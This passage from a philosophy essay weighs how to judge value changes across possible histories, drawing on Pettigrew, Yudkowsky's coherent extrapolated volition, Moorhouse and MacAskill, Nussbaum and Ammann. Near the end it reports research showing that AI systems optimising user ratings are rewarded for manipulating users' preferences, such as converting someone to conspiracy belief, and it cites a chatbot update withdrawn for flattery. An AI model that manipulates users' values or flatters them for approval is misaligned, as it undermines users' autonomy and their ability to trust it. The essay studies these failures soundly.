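People may also have good reason to approve of the path they are on. Suppose people abolished slavery on path B but kept it on the other two. Those on path B might approve of abolition because they had listened to former slaves, and leaving out their opinion would mean that only slaveholding societies judged it. People who live with a technology also know things about it that outsiders don't. It therefore makes more sense to discount approval that people would have given to any outcome than to ignore all approval from people on the path. People on path B should still have some say if they can explain what they learned from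 experience and how that experience could have turned them against abolition.

### Agreement between histories

People on paths B and C both rank A last. Their agreement may be evidence that A really is worse, but only if their opinions don't come from the same source.

Suppose a moral question has two possible answers, one of which is true. We start with no view about which it is, and people in any one history have a 60% chance of getting it right. If people in three histories independently reached the same answer, the chance that it was right would be about 77%. If a shared cause led all three to that answer, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the answer from one history, and the chance would still be 60%.

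Because human histories share a great deal, Street's argument implies that we should expect people on almost every path to value their children, whether or not an independent moral truth favours it. To a realist, this agreement is therefore weak evidence of such a truth. An anti-realist may still find it useful, because a value that people hold on every path can't be a product of one path in particular. If people on every path would condemn an outcome because it made children miserable, we can't dismiss their judgment as a local prejudice.

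People in different histories can also make the same mistake. For thousands of years, people in many civilisations accepted slavery, and free people in each had an interest in doing so. Perhaps people on nearly every path would eat animals and have a similar interest in not thinking hard about what animals feel. Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree had different reasons to resist the conclusion. If people on path A preferred B to their own world, which nobody does in the table, they would be rejecting the outcome their upbringing had most inclined them to favour.

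### Paul and Pettigrew on a person's different selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Some of these experiences are also impossible to imagine beforehand. Someone who has never had a child may be unable to tell by imagining parenthood how much they would value it. Paul suggests that they could instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. That may be reasonable for one person, but a generation that adopted a technology out of curiosity would also be experimenting on its descendants.

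The same difficulty affects the cross-path standard, because we may be unable to imagine how our world would look to someone from a very different one. Howard points out that parents can predict what their child will think without imagining what it is like to be deaf, by asking people who grew up with and without implants. We can't ask people from a history that never happened. The nearest substitutes are communities that refused a technology, but their members live among people who use it, and they may have refused it because their values were already unusual.

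Paul and Cass Sunstein also criticised a test that Sunstein had co-written for government "nudges". A nudge steers people's choices by changing how the options are presented, as when a cafeteria lists healthy food first. Under the test, a nudge is acceptable if people judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein objected that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values.

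In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) shows that asking people both before and after doesn't solve the problem. He treats a person as a collection of selves at different times, with the self who makes a decision acting on behalf of all of them. Each self rates whole lives, and the deciding self weights the ratings and adds them up. He gives invented ratings for two people deciding whether to adopt a child.

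| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

If either person stays child-free, their ratings don't change. Suppose both give a weight of ¾ to their present self's ratings and ¼ to their future self's. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 and staying child-free scores 12, so this person should adopt despite not wanting to now. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 and staying child-free scores 120. This person should stay child-free, even though they would prefer being a parent both before and after adopting, because after adopting they would value their life very little.

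Pettigrew's method counts only the selves who exist in the life being rated, so it isn't a cross-path standard. Its sum for the child-free life leaves out the happy parent's later rating of 4, because someone who stays child-free never becomes that parent.

With the same weights, his method scores the outcomes in the society's table at 6 for A, 7.5 for B and 6.75 for C. People on each path rate their own outcome at 9, which adds the same amount to every score, so present values decide the order. But if people on path A rated their outcome at 10 and later people got a weight of ¾, A would win with 8.75, against 8.5 for B and 8.25 for C. An outcome can therefore score higher because its path makes people more enthusiastic about it.

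### When the selves are different people

Pettigrew notes in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021) that whole societies face a similar problem when they try to shape the far future. Some of his reasons for giving weight to other selves also apply to societies. He thinks a person may owe something to a past self who made sacrifices, and a city may owe something to the generation that went without to build its sewers. He also thinks people should usually give some weight to future selves, whom their decisions affect.

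Other parts of the method are harder to apply. Pettigrew lets people give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien to them. Giving less weight to other people because they seem alien looks more like prejudice. He also lets people give no weight to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, as a vegetarian might with a past self who enjoyed meat. If a society did this, its present members would use their own values to decide which later people had a say, and later people could exclude their ancestors on the same grounds.

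Population size also matters. Pettigrew makes the weights add up to 1 but acknowledges that this may be implausible when different histories contain different numbers of selves. With such weights, a million people who rated their world 9 could outscore ten billion who rated theirs 8. If we added up everyone's ratings instead, ten billion people who rated their world 1 would outscore one billion who rated theirs 9. A society that chose by either sum might be choosing mainly for population size.

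The choice also determines who will exist to be counted. If we count only the people who will exist on a path, its later judges will all be people who live on it. Adding people from other paths would include many who will never exist. Those people have no claim on us, because Pettigrew counts future selves on the grounds that our decisions affect them, and no decision can make life better or worse for people who never exist.

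We can still consult the people of other possible histories as advisers, which avoids some of the trouble with weighting them. An adviser's opinion matters because of the knowledge and reasoning behind it, including whether it would survive more of both. The number of people who share it matters only if they reached it independently. If an empire taught its children to despise the weak, we could treat its citizens as a single adviser. A few citizens who had worked out what was wrong with that teaching might deserve more attention.

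## Whether reflection from different histories leads to the same values

Advisers from different histories would be much easier to use if they ended up giving the same advice. People on paths A, B and C disagree about which outcome is best, but they might stop disagreeing if they learned the relevant facts, removed the inconsistencies in their views and heard every argument. People could then judge every history by the same set of values, and it wouldn't matter which history actually happened.

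Anti-realists can hope that reflection would lead everyone to the same values as much as realists can. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* explains that the two could agree that all humans would reach the same ideals after a certain kind of reflection, and disagree only about whether those ideals are true. They could also agree that humans would never reach the same ideals, though the realist would add that one set of values is true anyway. Whether reflection would lead people to the same values is an empirical question, and nobody has watched people reflect for long enough to answer it.

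### What a fully informed person would want

People often want different things once they know more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who no longer wants to drink from a glass after learning that it contains poison. Someone else wants to see a man hanged until they learn that he is the defence lawyer and not the accused. **Full-information theories** hold that what is good for a person is roughly what they would want if they knew everything relevant. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* says the idea behind such theories is that we shouldn't judge a person's life by ends completely alien to that person.

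Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reminders of the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked in 1986 what a fully informed person would want their actual, less informed self to want. In one of his examples, a homesick traveller craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want his uninformed self to want clear fluids. Railton's question is better than asking what the informed person would want for themselves, because someone who knew everything wouldn't need a map but would want their lost self to have one.

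Murphy (1999) notes another difference. Brandt required knowledge only of established facts, whereas Railton required full information. This matters for comparing histories because which facts people have established depends on their history.

In 1989, David Lewis gave more weight to imagination. For him, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes they didn't therefore does not value smoking. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. Lewis left open whether all people share these dispositions. If they don't, something can be a value for some people and not for others.

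In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that a person has a reason to do something only if all fully rational people would want it done in that person's circumstances. If such people would never agree, nobody has reasons of this kind. Railton's and Lewis's theories could give the people on each path their own corrected row in the table of ratings for outcomes A, B and C, but Smith's theory requires all the corrected rows to match.

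Some philosophers hope that reflection from different histories would lead to the same values, because moral views have tended to converge over time. But views can converge for reasons unrelated to argument, and *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* concludes that a moral realist who relies on the trend also needs a history of what caused it. Chance, economic fit and pressure to conform could each explain the modern part of the trend.

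### The order of experiences

Knowing everything about a way of life seems to require knowing what it is like to live it. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) discusses choices such as whether to live a religious or a secular life. Each life would give the chooser different loves and hates, and a full-information theory requires one person to compare all these lives. According to a review by Norlin (1995), one of Rosati's arguments starts from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had lived every possible life might no longer care about the same things as the person being advised.

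David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. If the adviser learns about possible lives by living them one after another, the earlier lives will change how the later ones feel. For example, a retired concert pianist can't find out what an Amish upbringing is like for someone who doesn't know what else the world offers. Wiping the adviser's memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end could avoid this, but it is hard to say how one mind would respond to them all, and the response might depend on which memories came back first.

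Suppose we score how much a person values closeness to others over privacy, from 0 to 10, and two people start at 5 (the numbers are invented). Each spends a year in a village where everyone knows everyone's business and a year in a city where hardly anyone knows anyone, but in the opposite order.

- In the village, people who score 5 or more feel welcome and move up 3 points. People who score less feel watched and move down 1.
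- In the city, people who score 5 or less feel free and move down 3 points. People who score more feel lonely and move up 1.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | After many more years in both places |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Village first | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| City first | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

One person now cares only about closeness and the other only about privacy, even though both have lived in both places and neither has made a mistake of fact or reasoning. Their values are stable, because more experience of either place only strengthens the values each already has.

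A defender of full information could reply that the two people haven't learned the same things. One knows what the village is like for someone with no strong feelings either way, while the other knows it only as someone who already loved the city. This is true, but nobody can visit both places first, so nobody could be fully informed in this sense. Averaging the two results gives 5, the score they started with, and neither has an obvious reason to defer to it.

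The order of experiences does not have to affect people's final values. If a year in either place moved everyone halfway towards a score of 6, two people who started at 0 and 10 would be less than 0.01 apart after ten years, whichever order they chose. The order problem shows that full information might not lead to agreement, but how often it would fail to do so depends on human psychology.

The order in which people learn plain facts probably matters less than the order in which they experience ways of living. Someone who learns that harmful magic doesn't exist no longer has a reason to punish witches, whether they learn this before or after learning about germs. Histories with different technologies seem most likely to differ on values that people acquire by living with something, and order matters more for these. For example, people from our world who spent ten years in a world without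 books would already be readers when they arrived, so their experience would differ from that of people who had never read.

### Extrapolating what humanity wants

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to everyone at once. He asked what a very powerful AI should aim for if its programmers didn't want to impose their own moral opinions on the world. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and a helpful friend would take that into account. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want, in this sense, if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". The AI would then act where these wishes agree.

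He described three problems the attempt might run into. **Spread** means that a person's future wishes are unpredictable, perhaps because they depend on choices the person hasn't made yet. **Muddle** means that the wishes contradict each other, as when someone would refuse a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't. **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, ranging from a result they would readily agree with to one they would find incomprehensible.

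Yudkowsky thought the wishes of our distant future selves should count more as reasons not to do something than as reasons to do it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that those future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He also wanted the AI to leave options open where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't yet made.

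The proposal starts from the values of people alive today, which already depend on their histories. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know how patterns develop on a grid of cells that switch on and off. If the hunter-gatherer came to share the scientist's interest, it would be as hard to separate learning from new habits as it was in the case of the medieval visitor who lived among people with mortgages.

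Yudkowsky accepted that the starting point might matter. Different reasonable definitions of what people would want might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He didn't mind which one humanity ended up with, as long as it was a nice place to live. But judging which places are nice also requires a standard, and people from different histories might disagree about that too.

Yudkowsky also considered whether today's people should be able to reject the result. An American from 1800 who saw the country in 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by interracial marriage. Because he expected even a very good future to contain something that would horrify us, Yudkowsky was wary of giving earlier generations a veto. He was also wary of trusting the process without anyone checking the result, and he considered appointing a broad-minded person who could see the result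 and approve or stop it.

People with opposed values might agree on how to reflect. Yudkowsky imagines unusually cautious terrorists who are building an AI. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist who was building one. Telling the atheist to obey the Qur'an would be useless, so they would look for advice that might correct anyone's deepest mistakes, and then follow it themselves. This is a good reason to think such agreement is possible. But the terrorists accept the method partly because they expect it to convert everyone to Islam, and they might abandon it if they learned it wouldn't.

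### Who decides how to reflect

In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealised values, Carlsmith doubts that any method of reflection has special authority. He examines an anti-realist theory on which things are valuable for a person because an improved version of that person would value them. This theory has no independent standard of value, so we can't choose the method of improvement by checking which one gets the right answers, in the way that we can use a clock to check who is good at telling the time.

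A person with full information would be very strange, even though full information seems the most neutral choice. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. It says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but it can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. It may have seen something precious, or it may have become so alien that its opinions should mean nothing to him.

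Information also doesn't settle conflicts between values. Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child. If they can find no morally relevant difference between the two, they can become consistent by giving more to charity, caring less about the drowning child, or deciding that distance matters after all. Learning more facts about the two cases won't necessarily tell them which to choose.

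Letting people reflect in whatever way they now prefer has two problems. They may be torn between methods, and they may prefer one that protects their mistakes. A slave owner might agree to reconsider anything as long as he never had to listen to slaves. We could say that a wiser version of him wouldn't want to reflect this way, but then we have to explain what makes that version wiser, which again requires choosing a method of reflection.

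Checking whether the person a method produced would approve of it doesn't help either. A process that brainwashed someone into loving paperclips could also convince them that it had enlightened them. This is another case of ratification, in which people approve of the reflection that shaped their values rather than the history that did.

Carlsmith thinks reflection could still rule some values out, even if his improved selves disagreed about a great deal. Hardly any of them, for example, would want to devote their lives to eating bricks. He treats these selves as possible advisers whom he is free to ignore. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith thought the friend could reject that self and its values. This makes reflection partly a matter of deciding what to care about, and people on different paths could decide differently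 without any of them making a mistake.

One of Carlsmith's readers added that waiting for reflection to produce agreement, then deferring to the outcome, risks little for people who are unsure what to value but more for people with firm convictions. Someone who already cares deeply about animals, for example, might give up a cause worth fighting for because an arbitrary procedure happened to produce different values.

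### How far reflection might take people

Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, also doubt that people would converge. They give several reasons to think it unlikely that most people with power would come to see what makes the future good and want to bring it about.

Much of today's agreement is about things that are useful whatever one's aims. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what one wants can both support curing malaria. Once technology has dealt with disease and poverty, the first might favour a life of continuous bliss with hardly any wants left to satisfy, and the second might think that a poor life. They would disagree because their aims differ, as do those of the utilitarians and religious believers who both approve of charity.

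People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values could move further apart as they do more. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. A footnote in the Forethought essay models reflection as a random walk, in which the average distance between two people grows with the square root of time. On this model, people who reflected for a hundred times as long would end up ten times as far apart on average.

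The model assumes that nothing pulls the walkers towards the same place, but optimists about convergence dispute this. In the village and city example, everyone converged when they moved halfway towards 6 each year. The random walk is a good reply to the claim that present agreement guarantees future agreement, but it gives no independent reason to expect people to drift apart.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention some evidence that values are diverging today. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev found in 2024 that Western countries' views on matters such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia had moved further from those of the rest of the world over the previous forty years. Moorhouse and MacAskill had not checked the study closely, and it does not measure how people's opinions would change if they reflected.

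*Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes how new concepts could make people's values diverge or converge. People with similar values might disagree when they have to restate those values in new terms, while people with different values might find that they care about aspects of the same thing. For example, people who all care about keeping patients alive might disagree about whether a brain-dead patient on a ventilator is still alive. Someone who values the soul and someone who values the mind might find, after learning more about the brain, that both care about conscious experience.

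Moorhouse and MacAskill think full agreement is very unlikely if anti-realism is true, because facts and consistency leave too many questions open. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters must decide which of a vast range of possible experiences are best, including some that no human has ever had. They must also decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their present views.

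If moral realism is true, people have something to converge on, but they might not act on it. The true morality might seem alien to most of them. If believing a moral truth always motivates people, they may avoid learning truths that would demand large sacrifices, as some people avoid hearing about charities. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and carry on as before. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that realism will lead to a good future, but it matters less for judging past changes, because people who see that their world was a mistake can say so without acting on it.

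Optimists can reply that many moral disagreements are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better evidence would settle some of these disputes, and advanced AI might settle many more and expose errors in people's reasoning. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this but don't expect every disagreement to disappear. People might also refuse AI advice, or choose AI advisers that never question their starting beliefs, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook.

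Optimists also point out how much human beings share. Nearly everyone has known pain, affection and dependence on others, and people who reflect often reach conclusions that their former selves would have accepted after hearing the arguments. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the preferences people share are far too weak to lead everyone to the same very specific view of the best future. Some commentators on a draft expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what those people want, which would help reconcile their values. The reply was that people may change so much by then that their expectation is like a six-year-old's that he will stay best friends with a classmate forever.

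How much agreement we need depends on what we want to judge. Moorhouse and MacAskill think only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value that is possible, so even small differences in values could be disastrous by each side's standards. This is close to the assumption that could leave us trusting only one person. But people don't need to agree about the best possible experience to agree that a world with clean water is better than one with cholera. Reflection might therefore settle whether some technological changes were improvements without settling which distant future would be ideal. It would help less with judging books, because people on each path might still value different things after learning all the facts.

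A critic in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* questions the search for an ideal future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a ship looking for a small island, which they think it will probably miss. The critic therefore suggests improving the ship so that it reliably reaches better waters. This is sensible where people agree on which futures are better, but where they disagree, they still have to decide whose values to use.

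### Trading when values differ

People who still disagree after reflection may be able to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want an ordinary utopia of happy, free human lives, while a minority want as much well-being as possible in the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both groups might think the result nearly ideal. People can also combine what they value. Those who care about bliss and those who care about wisdom might agree to create a society whose members had both.

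Trade works best when people want different things. Two groups that want every resource for worshipping different gods have more in common with each other than with environmentalists, but each might gain more by trading with the environmentalists. Trade also becomes harder if everyone always wants more. Two groups that both want to fill as many galaxies as possible in their own way may have little to offer each other, while a person who wants one beautiful valley is easy to satisfy. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse allows that someone might be content with their own part of the universe as long as nothing morally repugnant happened elsewhere, and trade could be enough for that person.

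Threats could spoil much of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats and the other 99% on good things. If a unit of harm matters as much as a unit of good, the total falls from 100 to 98. If harm matters a hundred times as much, the total falls to −1. A legal system might prevent such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would accept one that reliably did so.

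Trade also depends on enough different people having power. A dictator has little need to bargain, and a majority could ban whatever a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill still think trade between groups that partly differ is more promising than general agreement. MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to between 5% and 10% because of the arguments in the essay.

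But a trade can't include anyone from a history that never happened. All the parties come from one path, and what each of them gets depends on how much power they have and what would happen without a trade. If path A gave most of the world to its soldiers, the soldiers would have the most to bargain with. Everyone on path A might accept the result because they could do no better, while people on path B would still think it was terrible.

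## Judging how values were changed

The soldiers on path A may love war because they studied and argued about it for years, or because the army drugged them as boys. Someone who can't say whether path A or path B has the better values could still object to the drugging. Several writers have therefore proposed judging the process that changed people's values rather than the values themselves. If people on different paths could agree on which processes were fair, they might be able to discount some people's judgments without first deciding who is right about war.

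### Sour grapes

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fable against utilitarians who judge social choices by how well they satisfy people's wants. These utilitarians would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him.

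Elster contrasts this adaptive preference with character planning, in which people know that something is out of reach and deliberately reshape their wants. A Stoic does this by practising wanting less, whereas the fox changes his mind without noticing. Elster also notes that the fox disparages what he can't have, while people who plan their characters tend to think better of what they can have. He adds that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, while preferences formed by learning seldom do. Someone with adaptive preferences might prefer the city while living there and the country after moving.

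This contrast is hard to turn into a test. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that people form most preferences unconsciously, including the wish to sleep at night, and nobody objects to those. Asking whether people want the preferences they have doesn't help either. Colburn borrows Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who was brought up to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If she taught herself to enjoy washing up, she would be following a wish that her upbringing had given her. Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, proposes that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes does not, but the obedient wife's preferences might end up perfectly coherent.

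Colburn's own answer is that some influences work only while they stay hidden. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. People who learned that this was the only reason for their craving would have to find another reason for it or disown the craving. Likewise, the fox couldn't go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. By contrast, people who plan their own character know what is influencing them.

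### Wants that people never had

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum discusses women who, unlike the fox, who once wanted the grapes, had never wanted what they lacked. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently didn't think they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy. Afterwards they were better off but much less content. They kept flies off their food, washed more often and protested to the local government about the water.

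Nussbaum also cites a survey that Amartya Sen used to make a similar point. In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, researchers asked widows and widowers near Calcutta about their health. 45.6% of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group.

When feminists say such things, critics accuse them of telling other women what to want. Nussbaum replies that people also say the same about themselves. Jawaharlal Nehru, for example, writing in a British prison, compared Indians under British rule to servants in a country house who had come to accept their place as natural.

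Nussbaum doesn't think all adaptation is bad. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to fly like birds. Most people are better off giving up such wishes, though doing so seems to fit Elster's description of sour grapes. She thinks the village women's case is different because they had adjusted to lacking things everyone has a right to, such as health and adequate food. She defends a list of these central goods, which gives a plausible answer about the village. But anyone who uses the list is no longer judging only the process, because they must already think that clean water matters more than becoming a great opera singer.

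Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences more broadly in 2009. He argued that many of them are rational and worth pursuing, and that people can identify which ones by appraising their own preferences. For example, someone who failed to get into medical school and came to love nursing can think about how that happened and still endorse the love of nursing. Bruckner admits that some kinds of reflection are inadequate, because people can endorse contradictory preferences, and that requiring full information would demand too much. His test is also weak where the process changed the standards people use to appraise themselves, as with the obedient wife, who would endorse her obedience.

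### Five tests and a drug

These and other writers have suggested at least five tests of how people's values changed.

- **Accurate information:** people knew the facts that bore on the change.
- **No manipulation:** nothing bypassed their reasoning or worked only by staying hidden.
- **Real alternatives:** they could have refused without ruining their lives. Elster suggests that necessity can't have shaped a want if the person was free to act on it and free not to.
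- **Reversibility:** they can go back.
- **Endorsement before and after:** they wanted the change beforehand and approve of it now. Von Weizsäcker relies on approval beforehand at every step.

Comparing the spread of contraception with a hypothetical drug that makes people content with losing their freedom shows how the tests work. In one version of the drug example, a dictator secretly adds it to the water supply. In another, people choose to take it after reading an accurate leaflet, and anyone who wants the antidote can get it for free.

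| | Contraception | Drug in the water | Drug taken by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information | Partly | No | Yes |
| No manipulation | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Real alternatives | For most users | No | Yes |
| Reversibility | For most users, hardly for society | Only in principle | Yes |
| Endorsement before | Divided | No | Yes |
| Endorsement after | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

Contraception has a mixed record. Many women who took the pill in the 1960s didn't know that it could cause blood clots, and in the mid-1970s Indian officials forced or pressed many poor men into sterilisation. A woman who stops taking the pill can't by herself bring back a society that expects chastity. It is hard to tell whether people endorsed the change in values beforehand, because they were choosing a product and a new sexual morality came with it. Many women badly wanted reliable contraception, but most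 Americans in the early 1970s still thought premarital sex was wrong in at least some cases. People born later couldn't endorse the change beforehand. They learned their values from parents and friends, as every generation does, so if we strictly required consent, we would have to condemn all upbringing.

The drug in the water passes only the test of later approval, while the drug taken by choice passes every test. The second drug even does better than contraception, although most people would think it much worse. One response is to trust the tests and let informed adults give up caring about freedom if they want to. Another is to say that the change is hard to reverse, because the drug removes any wish to take the antidote. But literacy is also hard to reverse, and hardly anyone who can read wishes they couldn't.

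Nussbaum treats this lack of regret as a good sign. Women who have learned to read or to stand up to violent husbands don't want to go back, so she thinks they have learned something and not merely adjusted. But people on the drug don't want to go back either. Her example of Hamida Khala is a better reply. Khala, a traditional Muslim woman, regretted giving up the veil and wished in some respects to return to it, but she fiercely opposed making it compulsory for women in Pakistan. She could still compare the two ways of life and wanted other women to be able to choose, whereas people on the drug may remember freedom but can no longer see why anyone would want it.

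Colburn claims that an independent choice must be free of hidden influence, but leaves open whether that is enough. The drug taken by choice passes this test, because people stay content even though they know the drug made them so. This suggests that the test isn't enough, because people may also need to remain able to question what they have come to value.

### Changes that people can correct

In *1. Premise one*, the researcher Nora Ammann (2023) argues that people's values change throughout life. They may replace a value, as when someone who ate meat comes to think animals matter morally. They may add one, as when someone who values courage comes to value compassion too. Or they may refine one, as when someone who thought honesty meant saying nothing false decides that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

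In Ammann's sense, a change is genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might decide that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If only one of these outcomes had been possible, the child would have been growing into a value already there. Ammann thinks genuine change is unavoidable, because nobody starts life with views about everything they will meet. A theory that allowed no change would therefore be useless, and we need to know which changes are legitimate.

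In later posts, Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz, and tries to judge how their values changed without judging whether jazz is worth loving. One explores it with a friend and could lose interest at any time, while the other joins a cult that lets its members hear nothing else. Only the first person can keep correcting the course of the change. Ammann bases the legitimacy of a value change on self-determination, and argues that people who want to develop their own values have reason to protect other people's ability to do so.

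This view is demanding, since it implies that nobody should press a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful unless the people it changed could back out. One reader thought such a change might be acceptable if people would endorse it both now and after learning far more. Ammann worries that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

The drug taken by choice fails Ammann's test because it removes people's interest in correcting anything. Contraception largely passes, since people who grew up with it can still argue against it, and some do. Both verdicts seem right, but they depend on the view that being able to revise one's values matters a great deal, and someone who would press the peace button thinks it matters less than ending war.

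### A model of preferences that an AI can change

Ammann warns against both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* to show how hard it is to avoid both.

In the usual model, an AI system in situation *s* takes action *a*, reaches a new situation *s′* and gets a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). Designers look for the way of acting that gives the highest total reward. *R* never changes, as if the user's preferences were fixed. Carroll and colleagues add the user's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the probability of each next *s* and θ depends on the current ones and the action. The system can therefore change the preferences used to judge it, and someone has to decide which θ's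 reward function to use at each step.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy material, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob rates being shown the material at −100 in his natural state and at +100 as a believer. Suppose the example runs for three steps and Bob starts in his natural state, where doing nothing scores 0.

| Whose ratings count | Show the material every time | Do nothing every time |
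|---|---:|---:|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each moment | 100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 |

A system that aims to please Bob moment by moment converts him, because doing so loses 100 at the first step but gains 100 at each later step. If only his final ratings count, the system gains by converting him even when there is only one step. Using his initial ratings prevents the conversion here. But if he had started as a believer, using them would reward the system for keeping him a believer, and for converting him again if he stopped believing by chance.

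Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of success and find a problem with each.

| What counts as success | Problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfying the user's preferences at each moment | Rewards changing users into people who are easier to please |
| Satisfying the user's final preferences | Rewards any influence that ends in approval |
| Satisfying the user's initial preferences | Can hold users to views they would have outgrown, and can still reward harmful influence |
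| Satisfying the preferences the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on those preferences, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Satisfying preferences at each moment without altering how they develop | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Satisfying current preferences, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less useful and still rewards quick influence |
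| Satisfying one chosen set of preferences | Someone must choose the set, and it can still reward harmful influence |
| Doing at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the user could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

The user's initial and final preferences correspond to the present-values and later-values standards. Relying on initial preferences could lead a system to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry, which he would then hate, and would keep him writing because his earlier self wanted to be a poet. Similar problems arise if we use the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant, or treat his ambition as the only preference that counts.

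Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead may favour clickbait, which gets clicks now but makes users trust the system less later. Looking further ahead gives it a reason to avoid clickbait, but also time to benefit from converting Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the user can never return to the original set. If users would give higher average ratings after the change than the system could get without it, then over a long enough period the system does best by changing their preferences.

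The last definition in the table also rules out a way of acting if another permitted one would be better by one set of preferences and no worse by the rest. It allows beneficial influence if every self the user could become considers it no worse than inaction. Bob's natural self objects to any conspiracy material, so the system can only do nothing.

The same ratings could describe a very different case, in which the system gives Bob piano lessons that he hates until they turn him into someone who loves the piano. Many people would want the system to influence him in this case, so the ratings alone can't show whether a change is fair. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let people rate the way their preferences are changed. If it did, Bob could reject trickery and accept lessons, but his later self might rate trickery differently.

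The 2024 paper also connects the model to chatbots. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which resembles using final preferences and can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Watching values change

Bob's ratings at the start and the end leave out what happened in between. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied people whose values were still changing. They started from the Collingridge dilemma. People can alter a technology early on, when they don't know what it will do, but it is hard to alter by the time they know. The values they use to evaluate it may also have changed by then.

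Kudina and Verbeek examined online discussions about Google Glass to see how people were giving privacy new meanings. They hoped to make modest predictions about values from evidence of how they were already shifting. People in these discussions could say what bothered them about Glass before they got used to it, while Google could still change the product. Such a record would also help with the tests, because it might show whether people later accepted cameras after someone answered their objections or after they tired of objecting. It can't show where their values would have settled, and people who argue online may not be typical.

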